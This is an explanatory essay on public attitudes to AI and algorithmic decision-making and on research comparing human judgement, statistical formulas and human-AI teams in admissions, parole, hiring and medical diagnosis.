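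Quinnipiac's results by income suggest that using AI may make people more willing to accept it as an assistant. Among employed people, 62% of those with household incomes above $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% of those below $50,000. For the medical scan, 8% of the richer group and 20% of the poorer group wanted to rely on a human alone, while very few in either group wanted AI alone (5% and 3%). The groups differ in many other ways, including the medical care they are used to, so AI use may not be the cause.

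Workers who use AI are also reluctant to take orders from it. Quinnipiac asked whether people would accept a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, and 80% were unwilling. The share was higher among white-collar workers (88%), half of whom used AI in their jobs, than among blue-collar workers (81%), 18% of whom did.

Young adults interact with AI far more often than older people do, yet they are less comfortable with their doctors using it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 68% of adults under 30 said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over (Pasquini, *Appendix*, 2026).

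All these polls are American, so we can't infer from them which decisions Indians or Germans would want humans to make. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on public opinion in more than 30 countries, which covers subjects such as general sentiment, jobs and trust in institutions. But general sentiment is a poor measure of who people think should decide, since someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still want a human judge.

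### What people do when they have a choice

People's answers about who should decide may not match what they do. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* reports that 32% of adults surveyed in early 2026 were turning to AI for health information and advice. In a poll of 1,501 adults that May, more than a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

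Far more people had acted on an AI answer without checking it than told the Rutgers researchers that AI should have the final say. Acting on an unchecked answer comes close to letting AI decide, but the question may have been minor, such as how long to boil an egg. These people also chose to ask and could have ignored the reply, whereas a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software can't ignore the decision.

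People seem more cautious about acting on AI's financial advice than about asking for it. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* reports that, as of March 2026, 14% of 1,000 adults had used AI to research financial topics. Only 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment. Even these people made the final decision themselves, using AI as an adviser.

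None of these surveys gave people a real choice between a human and an AI decision-maker. A bank could offer one by letting loan applicants choose between software and a loan officer, and could randomly vary how long the officer takes. Suppose 90% chose the officer when both answered immediately, but only 40% did when the officer needed three days. Most applicants would then prefer a human, but many of them wouldn't wait three days for one, and a survey question that didn't mention a delay would miss that.

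Even a real choice would show only what people want for themselves. A loan applicant may choose whichever seems more likely to approve the loan, a person or software, and a prisoner who expects the parole board to dislike him might prefer software. Most people who answer a survey about parole will never face a parole board, and they may be thinking about their own safety or about what is fair to prisoners in general. Their opinions still matter for what the law should allow, but they can't show whether prisoners would choose a person or software.

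## Why do people think holistic decisions need human judgement?

Pollsters have mostly asked which decisions people want humans to make, not why. Psychologists have looked for the reasons, usually by describing the same decision to different people and changing only whether a person or a machine makes it. People may think that a machine ignores context, that it will miss what is unusual about their own case, or that it lacks the feelings a moral choice requires. They may also want a person to be accountable for the decision, or they may have stopped trusting software after seeing it make a mistake.

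In this research, an "algorithm" is any fixed procedure for making a forecast or decision, from a points system to a statistical model. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes between reluctance based on beliefs about an algorithm's ability and a dislike of choosing algorithms at all. Better AI should eventually change those beliefs, but it may not change the dislike.

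A college applicant might have averaged 3.9 out of 4 in her first year of high school, 2.7 in her second, when her father was seriously ill, and 3.9 in her third. Her overall average would be 3.5, the same as a student who got 3.5 every year. A formula that uses only the overall average would treat the two alike, but an admissions officer who learned of the illness from her essay might judge her differently.

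### Being reduced to a number

Many people think a fair decision must consider the whole person, and that an algorithm can't do this. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) divides this complaint into two steps. In the first, quantification, the algorithm turns a person's qualities into numbers or leaves them out. In the second, decontextualisation, it fails to account for how the facts bear on one another. For the applicant, quantification produces the 2.7, and decontextualisation means judging that number without considering the illness.

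In their first experiment, 199 working adults read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff. Either managers or an algorithm had chosen the workers, taking "a variety of factors" into account. On a seven-point scale, people rated the managers' decisions at 4.92 for fairness and the algorithm's at 4.21. They thought the managers and the algorithm gave about the same weight to measurable things such as hours worked, but that the algorithm gave less to qualities such as leadership (4.53 against 5.43). Yet on average, they guessed that the algorithm considered about seven factors and the managers about six.

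In a larger experiment, 1,654 employees of a private university each read about one possible system for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either a human resources team or an algorithm would run the system, using either numbers, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as leadership skills.

| What employees read about | Average fairness (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Human team | 3.52 |
| Algorithm | 3.35 |
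| Qualities | 3.58 |
| Numbers | 3.30 |

The kind of facts mattered at least as much as whether an algorithm or a team weighed them, so part of the objection is to scoring people, whether or not a machine does it. All four averages are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that employees had a low opinion of all these systems. The effect of the algorithm was small: a randomly chosen employee who had read about the algorithm would have given a lower rating than one who had read about the team only about 53% of the time.

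Newman and colleagues also tested whether people would accept an algorithm if they knew what it looked at. They told 213 students to prepare for a video interview that could lead to job opportunities. Students who knew little about the scoring rated an algorithm and a human evaluator as about equally fair. Others learned that the evaluator would consider their past accomplishments, ideas, facial expressions and tone of voice. These details made the human evaluator seem fairer but did not make the algorithm seem fairer. The researchers conclude that people doubt an algorithm can use the right information even when it has it. The students may also have disliked the idea of software studying their faces.

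The link between lost context and unfairness is less certain than the effect on fairness. In most of the experiments, the same people rated both lost context and fairness in one questionnaire, and someone who dislikes algorithms may rate them poorly on everything. The university experiment avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned the facts each employee read.

People who understand algorithms well can share the objection. According to Newman and colleagues, Google's personnel analysts proposed using algorithms in hiring and promotion. The company's engineers rejected the algorithms, even though management could show that they were just as accurate as people and more efficient. The head of the analysts concluded that Google should "let people make people decisions".

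People should become less likely to believe that machines ignore context if they see machines taking it into account. A current language model can read the applicant's essay and include in its assessment that her grades fell in the year of the illness. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms might be capable of holistic analysis. But Harmon told Michigan Ross, the business school where he works, that people believe machines can never really "know" us. A good summary of her essay may not change the mind of someone who believes that.

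### "My case is different"

A person may accept that an algorithm works well for most people and still expect it to fail for her. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this worry "uniqueness neglect". People who have it think a machine learns from the typical case and applies the result to everyone, so it will misjudge anyone who isn't typical. An applicant, for example, might say that her 3.5 GPA means something different from other people's.

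Longoni and colleagues found that people were less likely to use health care from an AI provider than from a comparable human one, and would pay less for it. The reluctance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or asked about care for somebody else. These results support the explanation because a general distrust of machines would apply equally to other people's care.

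People were willing to trade this concern against others. In one experiment, they chose among medical providers who differed in type (human or AI), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature changed a provider's appeal. Being an AI lowered it by 29.78 points on average, and higher accuracy raised it by 26.54. It is unclear from the published table whether the 26.54 is for an accuracy increase of one percentage point or three. Either way, being a few percentage points more accurate would have made up for being an AI.

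People also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 52.23 points for the AI's disadvantage. If the distribution of their values was roughly bell-shaped, about 28% of them would have preferred the AI at the same price and accuracy.

Critics complained that Longoni and colleagues had overstated people's hostility to AI. In three of the experiments, people compared a human provider with an AI on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for the AI. Whenever the AI was more accurate, the average rating was between 4.6 and 6.0. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agreed that people don't always reject medical AI. Their claim was that people prefer a human if everything else is equal.

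The argument that an applicant's case is unique is weaker than it feels, because many applicants share similar circumstances, such as having had a seriously ill parent. If a college has records of 300 past students who had one bad year for family reasons, a statistical model could estimate from them how much such a year matters, while an admissions officer may remember a dozen cases. But the model can do this only if somebody recorded the reasons. If the college's data contain only grades, the applicant is right that the model will miss what sets her apart.

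### Moral choices without feelings

When a college considers an applicant, it must predict how well she will do and decide how much allowance she deserves for a bad year. Two admissions officers who agree on the prediction can still disagree about the allowance. Many people think such moral choices need a mind that can both think and feel, so a machine that can't feel shouldn't make them. Bigman and Gray tested this idea in nine studies, reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018).

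One study was about parole. The 240 people in the analysis read that parole decisions depend on a prisoner's remorse, criminal history, rehabilitation and likelihood of reoffending, as well as on emotional testimony from victims. Half read that a supercomputer called CompNet would decide, and half that a state committee would. On a five-point scale, the average acceptability rating was 1.80 for CompNet and 3.42 for the committee.

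They also rated each decision-maker's ability to think and feel, giving CompNet 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, and the committee 3.88 and 3.70. These differences accounted statistically for about 60% of the gap in acceptability. But people may have preferred the committee for its expertise or its right to speak for the public. Bigman and Gray described its members as legal and mental health experts and community representatives, and CompNet only as a computer that government agencies used for calculations, estimates and decisions.

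Fear of a bad result doesn't fully explain the aversion. In another study, people read about a child who would probably be paralysed without an operation that had a 5% chance of killing him. Either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decided to operate, and the child recovered. People still rated it more acceptable for the doctor to make the decision (3.43 against 2.71).

If people objected to machines mainly because they lack feelings, they should find a machine that seems to have some more acceptable. Bigman and Gray had people hear HealthComp speak either in a flat voice or in an expressive one, saying it had emotions. People rated the expressive version higher on ability to feel (1.95 versus 1.14), but only slightly higher on acceptability (2.43 versus 2.29), a difference that could be due to chance. The test is weak because even the expressive version scored near the bottom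 of the scale for feeling. People may also find a computer that claims to have emotions creepy.

Accuracy made a much bigger difference. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose between HealthComp and the doctor for the same kind of decision. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% chose HealthComp. But 72% chose HealthComp when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, so most participants didn't reject it just because it lacked feelings. The other 28% chose the doctor even though this meant 20 more failures in every 100 decisions.

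However, people seem to need to see the two figures side by side. In a further experiment, each person read about either the doctor or HealthComp and judged whether it was acceptable for the one they read about to decide. The text gave doctors' average success rate, 75%, but raising HealthComp's rate from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect. A poll question that mentions only AI gives people even less to compare it with, so it may make opposition look firmer than it would be in a real choice.

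### Someone to answer for the decision

Suppose the college rejects the applicant because its software recorded her grades but not the letter from the hospital. She will want to know why, and to show the letter to someone who can change the result. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) lists six standards people use to judge whether a procedure is fair, taken from work by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal. One is correctability, which includes being able to have wrong data replaced. A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes, but anyone it misjudged would still need a way to challenge the decision.

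Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but an organisation that relies on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" limits the right a great deal, because a decision is no longer solely automated if an officer properly considers each case with the software's help. The right to contest a decision also doesn't guarantee that a person made it, since software could decide the case and a human could hear the appeal.

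Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts duties on developers instead of giving rights to the people affected. Developers must design "high-risk" systems so that humans can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing their recommendations. Systems that decide on admission to education are on the high-risk list. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty would apply to them from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

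Some people want humans to stay responsible on moral grounds, however well AI performs. Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reports that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. This clearly includes parole decisions, but it is less obvious whether it includes college admissions. The Pope's position is about who should bear responsibility, so evidence that AI decides more accurately would not refute it.

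Experiments suggest that people want the human involved to have real power. Newman and colleagues asked 189 people about four ways of setting staff bonuses. People rated an algorithm as unfair even when the human resources team could adjust its results by up to 10%. They thought the process was about equally fair whether the team decided alone or had an algorithm as an optional aid. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's operation, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer. People in the medical experiments were also happy to use AI if a human oversaw its decisions.

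None of these results shows that people care about answerability in particular, because adding a human changes several things at once. The human may notice context, feel compassion or catch mistakes, and can take the blame. Researchers could isolate answerability by keeping the algorithm in charge of every decision and telling a random half of participants that a named official must explain each one and can overturn it on appeal.

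A right to human review is also worth less if the reviewer simply follows the machine. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute found that physicians working with an AI system struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted its suggestions. An admissions officer who hears appeals might have the same trouble, especially if the software is usually right.

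People may also expect too much of human explanations. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found that people resist medical AI partly because it seems hard to understand, and partly because they wrongly think they understand how human doctors decide. An officer might tell the applicant that her essay lacked focus when the real reason for his decision was that he was tired of reading essays.

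### Forgiving people but not formulas

People can also lose trust in an algorithm by watching it work. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play a business school admissions officer and predict how real students had done there. Both the participants and a statistical model based their predictions on the same eight facts about each student, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience.

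The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. In a practice round predicting the ranks of 15 students, one group saw how accurate the model's predictions were, one saw how accurate their own were, and one saw both. The fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's true rank.

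People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. This cost them money, because the model's predictions would have earned $1.78 on average and their own $1.38. The result was similar in a later experiment where people chose between the model and another person, so pride in one's own judgement isn't the only reason.

Seeing mistakes lowered people's confidence in the model much more than their confidence in themselves. Those who skipped the practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70, so people didn't start out believing that the task needed human judgement. Among those who had seen only the model perform, confidence in it was 2.49. People who had seen only their own mistakes rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, a drop that could be chance. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm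 Appreciation*, complain that other researchers often cite the 2015 study as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general.

Participants also had good reason to be disappointed in the model, which missed a student's true rank by 22 percentiles on average. Someone who guessed the 50th percentile every time would have missed by about 25, if the students were spread evenly across the ranks. But the participants' own predictions missed by nearly 27, so they were wrong to prefer them to the model's.

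One decent argument for judging software more harshly than people is that it may repeat a mistake more widely. If an admissions officer wrongly rejects a student with a sick parent, her colleagues may still treat similar students well, but software may make the same mistake with every such student at every college that uses it. A college could therefore be right to drop the software after one bad case, provided it has checked that the mistake is a pattern and that its officers don't make it more often.

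The reluctance weakens when people have some control. In a follow-up by the same three researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only 2%. But these people were using the algorithm themselves. The experiment on bonuses showed that letting someone else make a small adjustment does little to reassure people judging whether a decision is fair to staff. Similarly, being able to adjust an algorithm's decisions slightly may satisfy an admissions officer but not the applicant.

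### When people prefer the algorithm

In six experiments, Logg and colleagues found that members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They did so when estimating numbers from a picture and when predicting how popular songs would be or how attractive one person would find another. This preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than the public did, which made them less accurate.

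These results are compatible with the aversion found in other studies because the situations differ. Logg's participants were free to use or ignore the advice they received, whereas the university employees were judging a system that would decide their pay. An applicant might happily ask an algorithm which colleges would suit her but object if one of those colleges used an algorithm to reject her.

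Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, but that a task can be made to seem more objective. In one test, they ran two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm, and more people clicked on the one that presented data as the best way to choose a partner. If a subject as personal as dating can be made to seem objective, a college could probably do the same for admissions by describing them as a forecast of grades. That would make people less likely to ask how much allowance the applicant deserves, without answering the question.

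Castelo and colleagues also found that people used algorithms more for subjective tasks when the algorithms seemed to have more humanlike emotions. Giving a computer an expressive voice had no such effect in Bigman and Gray's research. Perhaps people will take dating advice from a machine that seems warm, but need more than a warm voice to let it decide whether a child has a dangerous operation.

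Recent experiments have found less aversion to algorithms than older ones might suggest. Antoniou (2025) asked people to rate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had produced the answers. Participants didn't systematically favour the human answers. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings were about equally divided. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, but many others did not.

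We can't conclude from this that language models have overcome the objection about context. Rating an answer about economics is very different from being judged by a machine. Americans' opinion of AI's hiring recommendations has also hardly changed since 2023, although far more of them now use chatbots. In the fairness experiments from 2015 to 2020, people mostly read a sentence or two about "an algorithm" and had to imagine what it could do. A better test would repeat those experiments with a system that asks the applicant about her bad year, discusses her answer and explains its decision.

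### If the AI judged better

Suppose the college proves that its system predicts students' success better than its officers do, including for students who had an illness in the family. The applicant could no longer reasonably object that the system ignores relevant context or can't handle unusual cases, because both objections are about how well it judges. She might still believe them, just as people still preferred their own forecasts to a better model's.

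She could still object to a machine deciding what she deserves. The experiment with the two success rates suggests that most people would drop this objection for a large enough gain in accuracy, but a substantial minority would not. As with parole, though, people may not agree on what counts as success. If some think the college should reward effort in hard circumstances and others think it should admit whoever will get the best grades, someone has to choose between these goals before the system can be used, and a better forecast of grades won't settle that choice.

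She would also still want someone to hear an appeal, because even an excellent system will reject some people wrongly. But a human wouldn't have to make every decision. The software could decide first, and an officer with the time and authority to overrule it could hear anyone who objects. People who told the Rutgers researchers that they didn't want AI to have the final say may still accept software that decides first, if they can appeal to such an officer.

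## Does human judgement make holistic decisions better?

An admissions officer who can overrule software improves its decisions only if the officer's changes are right more often than wrong. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. But people decided which facts the formulas should use, and often recorded those facts too. The research also covers only prediction, which is one part of the job of an admissions officer or a parole board.

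### Gathering facts and combining them

If an applicant's grades fell while her father was ill, the admissions officer has to find out about the illness and judge how badly it disrupted her year, then weigh that against her test scores and letters. Mechanical combination uses a fixed rule only for the weighing. A person can still read her essay and score the disruption from 0 to 10.

Experts can identify the relevant facts but still weigh them poorly. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded several features and then rated how severe the disease was overall. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

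The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" he meant a specialist's informal judgement, and by "statistical" a rule based on how often things had happened in the past. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited the comparison to cases where the specialist and the rule had the same information and there were only a few possible outcomes. He thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. His comparison therefore covers whether a prisoner will reoffend, but not what would help the prisoner settle into normal life.

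The earliest study Meehl found was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether he had held a job. He gave one point for each favourable fact and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Burgess then compared his formula with two prison psychiatrists, using 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% of the time for the first psychiatrist, 80% for the second and 86% for the formula. For predicted violations, the figures were 30%, 51% and 51%. The formula only just matched the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction, but it had to make a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

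### The broken leg

Meehl also made the best-known argument for human judgement. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula predicts that he will go this Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will rightly ignore the 90%, and no formula can include every rare fact that might be decisive.

Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but he insisted on counting how their exceptions turn out, because people can also see a broken leg where there isn't one. Imagine a formula that makes yes-or-no predictions about 100 applicants. It is right about 95 of them and wrong about five, each of whom has some unusual circumstance. An officer overrides it 20 times and catches all five true exceptions. The other 15 overrides turn right answers into wrong ones, which leaves

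95 + 5 − 15 = 85

correct predictions, ten fewer than the formula would have made alone. Even an officer who never misses a true exception can afford only four imaginary ones before the benefit is gone.

Real formulas for predicting human behaviour are much less accurate than that, which makes an imaginary exception less costly, because the formula may have been wrong anyway. If the formula is right about 70% of the 95 ordinary applicants and wrong about the five exceptions, it gets 66.5 right on average. With the same 20 overrides, the total is

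5 + 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 15 = 65.5

The officer still does slightly worse than the formula. If the officer overrode it only ten times, again including all five exceptions, the total would be 69.5, so an officer who rarely intervenes can help.

Researchers can indirectly test whether experts make better decisions when they depart from their usual way of weighing the facts. They use an expert's past judgements to calculate how much weight the expert usually gives each fact, then apply those same weights to every case. If the expert's departures came from insight, the expert would be more accurate than this "model of the judge". In a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, the model was more accurate than 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling two kinds of psychiatric patient apart. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues conclude in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and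 Admissions Decisions* that an expert who gives a fact extra weight for one particular applicant is typically making a mistake.

Dawes knew of one published exception. A researcher asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers correctly classified 74% of the firms, compared with 72% for the models built from their judgements. Goldberg rescaled the financial figures, some of which were very skewed, and found that 72% of the models were then more accurate than the officers they were based on. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, correctly classified 80% of the firms.

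These studies show that people weigh ordinary facts inconsistently, but the studies are a poor test of whether experts can spot a "broken leg", a rare fact that decides the case. Goldberg's psychologists saw only scores from a personality test, and the loan officers saw only five financial ratios. An expert who can't meet the patient or visit the firm has little chance of discovering such a fact.

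### How large is the formula's advantage?

According to Recht, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) published by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 predictions comparing people with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, and the two were within about five points of each other in 48%. People were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a second meta-analysis, from 2006, 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods, 38% were about even and 10% favoured people.

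The best figures for hiring and admissions come from Kuncel and colleagues, who in 2013 combined 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and later results, where 1 would be perfect.

Correlations are hard to picture, but they translate into something simpler. Pick two applicants at random and choose the one with the better prediction. If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, the chance that this applicant really does turn out better is

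1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For r = 0.44, the arcsine is 0.456. Dividing by 3.142 gives 0.145, so the chance is 64.5%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

| Later result | Correlation, formula | Correlation, holistic | Right choice between two, formula | Right choice between two, holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 | 64.5% | 59.0% |
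| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 | 65.6% | 65.2% |

For job performance, the formula makes five or six more right choices in every 100 pairs. Kuncel and colleagues describe the same difference as an improvement in prediction of more than 50%, since a correlation of 0.44 is 1.57 times one of 0.28. A company that hires thousands of people would notice the difference, but the formula would still choose the worse applicant in more than a third of pairs.

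The formula had the higher raw correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, and the exception involved only 38 students. The experts knew the jobs and organisations well, and they often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. But a formula fitted to one group of people looks more accurate on that group than it will on the next. After the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five results, though it never reversed. The studies date from 1943 to 2003, and most were small.

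Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that practitioners and policymakers seldom combine information mechanically, although doing so matches or beats combining it holistically in both hiring and education.

### Formulas that only add

Dawes showed that a college can often build a useful formula without a large database or a statistician. One of his examples compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Most people would struggle to say which is stronger.

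An equal-weight formula counts how many standard deviations each applicant is above or below the average on each measure, then adds the two numbers. Suppose test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 50, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The applicant with a 750 and a 3.3 is two standard deviations above average on the test and one below on grades, for a total of 1. The other applicant gets 0.6 for the test and 1 for grades, for a total of 1.6, and ranks higher.

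At the University of Oregon, Dawes used three measures of this kind (test scores, grades and how selective the student's previous college was) to predict how professors would later rate 111 graduate students. The equal-weight formula correlated 0.48 with the later ratings, and the admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19. The committee's figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the students. But in all four studies of real people that Dawes summarised, equal weights predicted better than the average human judge. In three of them, equal weights also predicted better than weights fitted statistically to one set of cases and applied to another.

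Even random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, provided that each fact counted in the right direction, because different weightings of the same facts usually produce similar rankings. If one formula counts grades double and another counts test scores double, their results have a correlation of 0.8 even when grades and test scores are unrelated. A person who agonises over the precise weights in each case therefore gains little and becomes less consistent.

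Such a formula still depends on human knowledge. Somebody had to realise that grades, test scores and the previous college were worth looking at, and that higher was better. Dawes thought that knowing what to look for was the real expertise.

### Is the comparison rigged?

Recht accepts the evidence but argues that the rules of Meehl's comparison guaranteed that statistical prediction would beat human judgement. Take 100 prisoners with identical records, of whom 70 will stay out of trouble if released. Anyone who has only those records can do no better than predict that all 100 will stay out of trouble, which is right 70 times. A board that tries to pick out the other 30 using only those records will be right about 58 times (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). When people and statistical methods have the same data and are scored on their average accuracy, the best method is to count what happened in the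 past.

The board could beat 70 if it knew something the records left out, such as which prisoners have a job waiting. But someone can then add that fact to the records, and the formula can use it too. People keep an advantage only with facts that are too rare to count or too hard to write down. There are fewer such facts than in 1954, because language models can now process essays and medical notes.

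Recht also quotes an early version of the complaint that every case is different. The psychologist Gordon Allport denied that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered arguments like this by pointing out that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be as useless as a statistician's.

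Recht's criticism explains why formulas outperform human judgement, but it doesn't justify a parole board ignoring that result. A board that decides thousands of cases ought to care how many it gets wrong. The criticism is stronger when the decision isn't limited to a few outcomes. A college might offer an applicant extra tutoring or a place a year later, and a formula that predicts only whether she will pass can't identify either option.

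### When people work with AI

Few institutions intend to leave important decisions to software alone, so in practice the most important comparison is between AI alone and a person who uses it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out results are.

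People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but adding a person to AI often did not help. The combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this, both using an AI that was right 73% of the time.

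| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who judged hotel reviews with an AI's help got four fewer answers right per 100 than they would have by following the AI every time. With birds, people got 17 more right per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which is the skill they need to spot real exceptions the AI has missed.

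Explaining the AI's advice, or showing how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average, but the type of task did. Combinations showed a loss when people had to choose between fixed options and an apparent gain when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, though the gain could be due to chance. Deciding whom to hire, admit or release is a choice between fixed options.

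Newer trials with language models, nearly all of them in medicine, show much the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In a diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they did not reliably beat the AI alone.

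These trials tend to be small, so failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), a randomised trial in China, needed an estimated 35 doctors per group to have a good chance of detecting a 16-point difference. Detecting a 4-point difference would have required 16 times as many, or 560 per group, so a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit from the doctor. However, GPT-4 is several generations old, and as AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews than the birds.

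There is also evidence on the other side. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. The arithmetic of voting shows how this can work. If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right

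0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

Pooling separate opinions keeps the doctor's view independent and doesn't require anyone to judge which opinion deserves more trust, unlike showing a doctor the AI's answer and letting the doctor decide. In Meehl's terms, people and AI both contribute information and a rule combines it.

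### Why a human reviewer may add little

When a person sees the AI's recommendation first, their opinion is no longer independent of it. In the study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with help from a language model. The researchers did not warn them that the model's answer or its citations were wrong for some questions. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

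This reliance is understandable, because the model was right on about 86% of the questions that could have come up in the study, so a busy doctor who followed it would usually be right too. Reliance becomes dangerous when the advice is consistently biased. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians pictures that explained the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

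Even an attentive reviewer helps less as the software improves, and can end up making its decisions less accurate. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the software's mistakes and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct decisions. If the software is right in 80 of 100 cases, the reviewer corrects 12 mistakes and adds 4, raising the number of correct decisions to 88. If the software is right in 95, the same reviewer corrects 3 mistakes and adds an average of 4.75, so the number of correct decisions falls to about 93.

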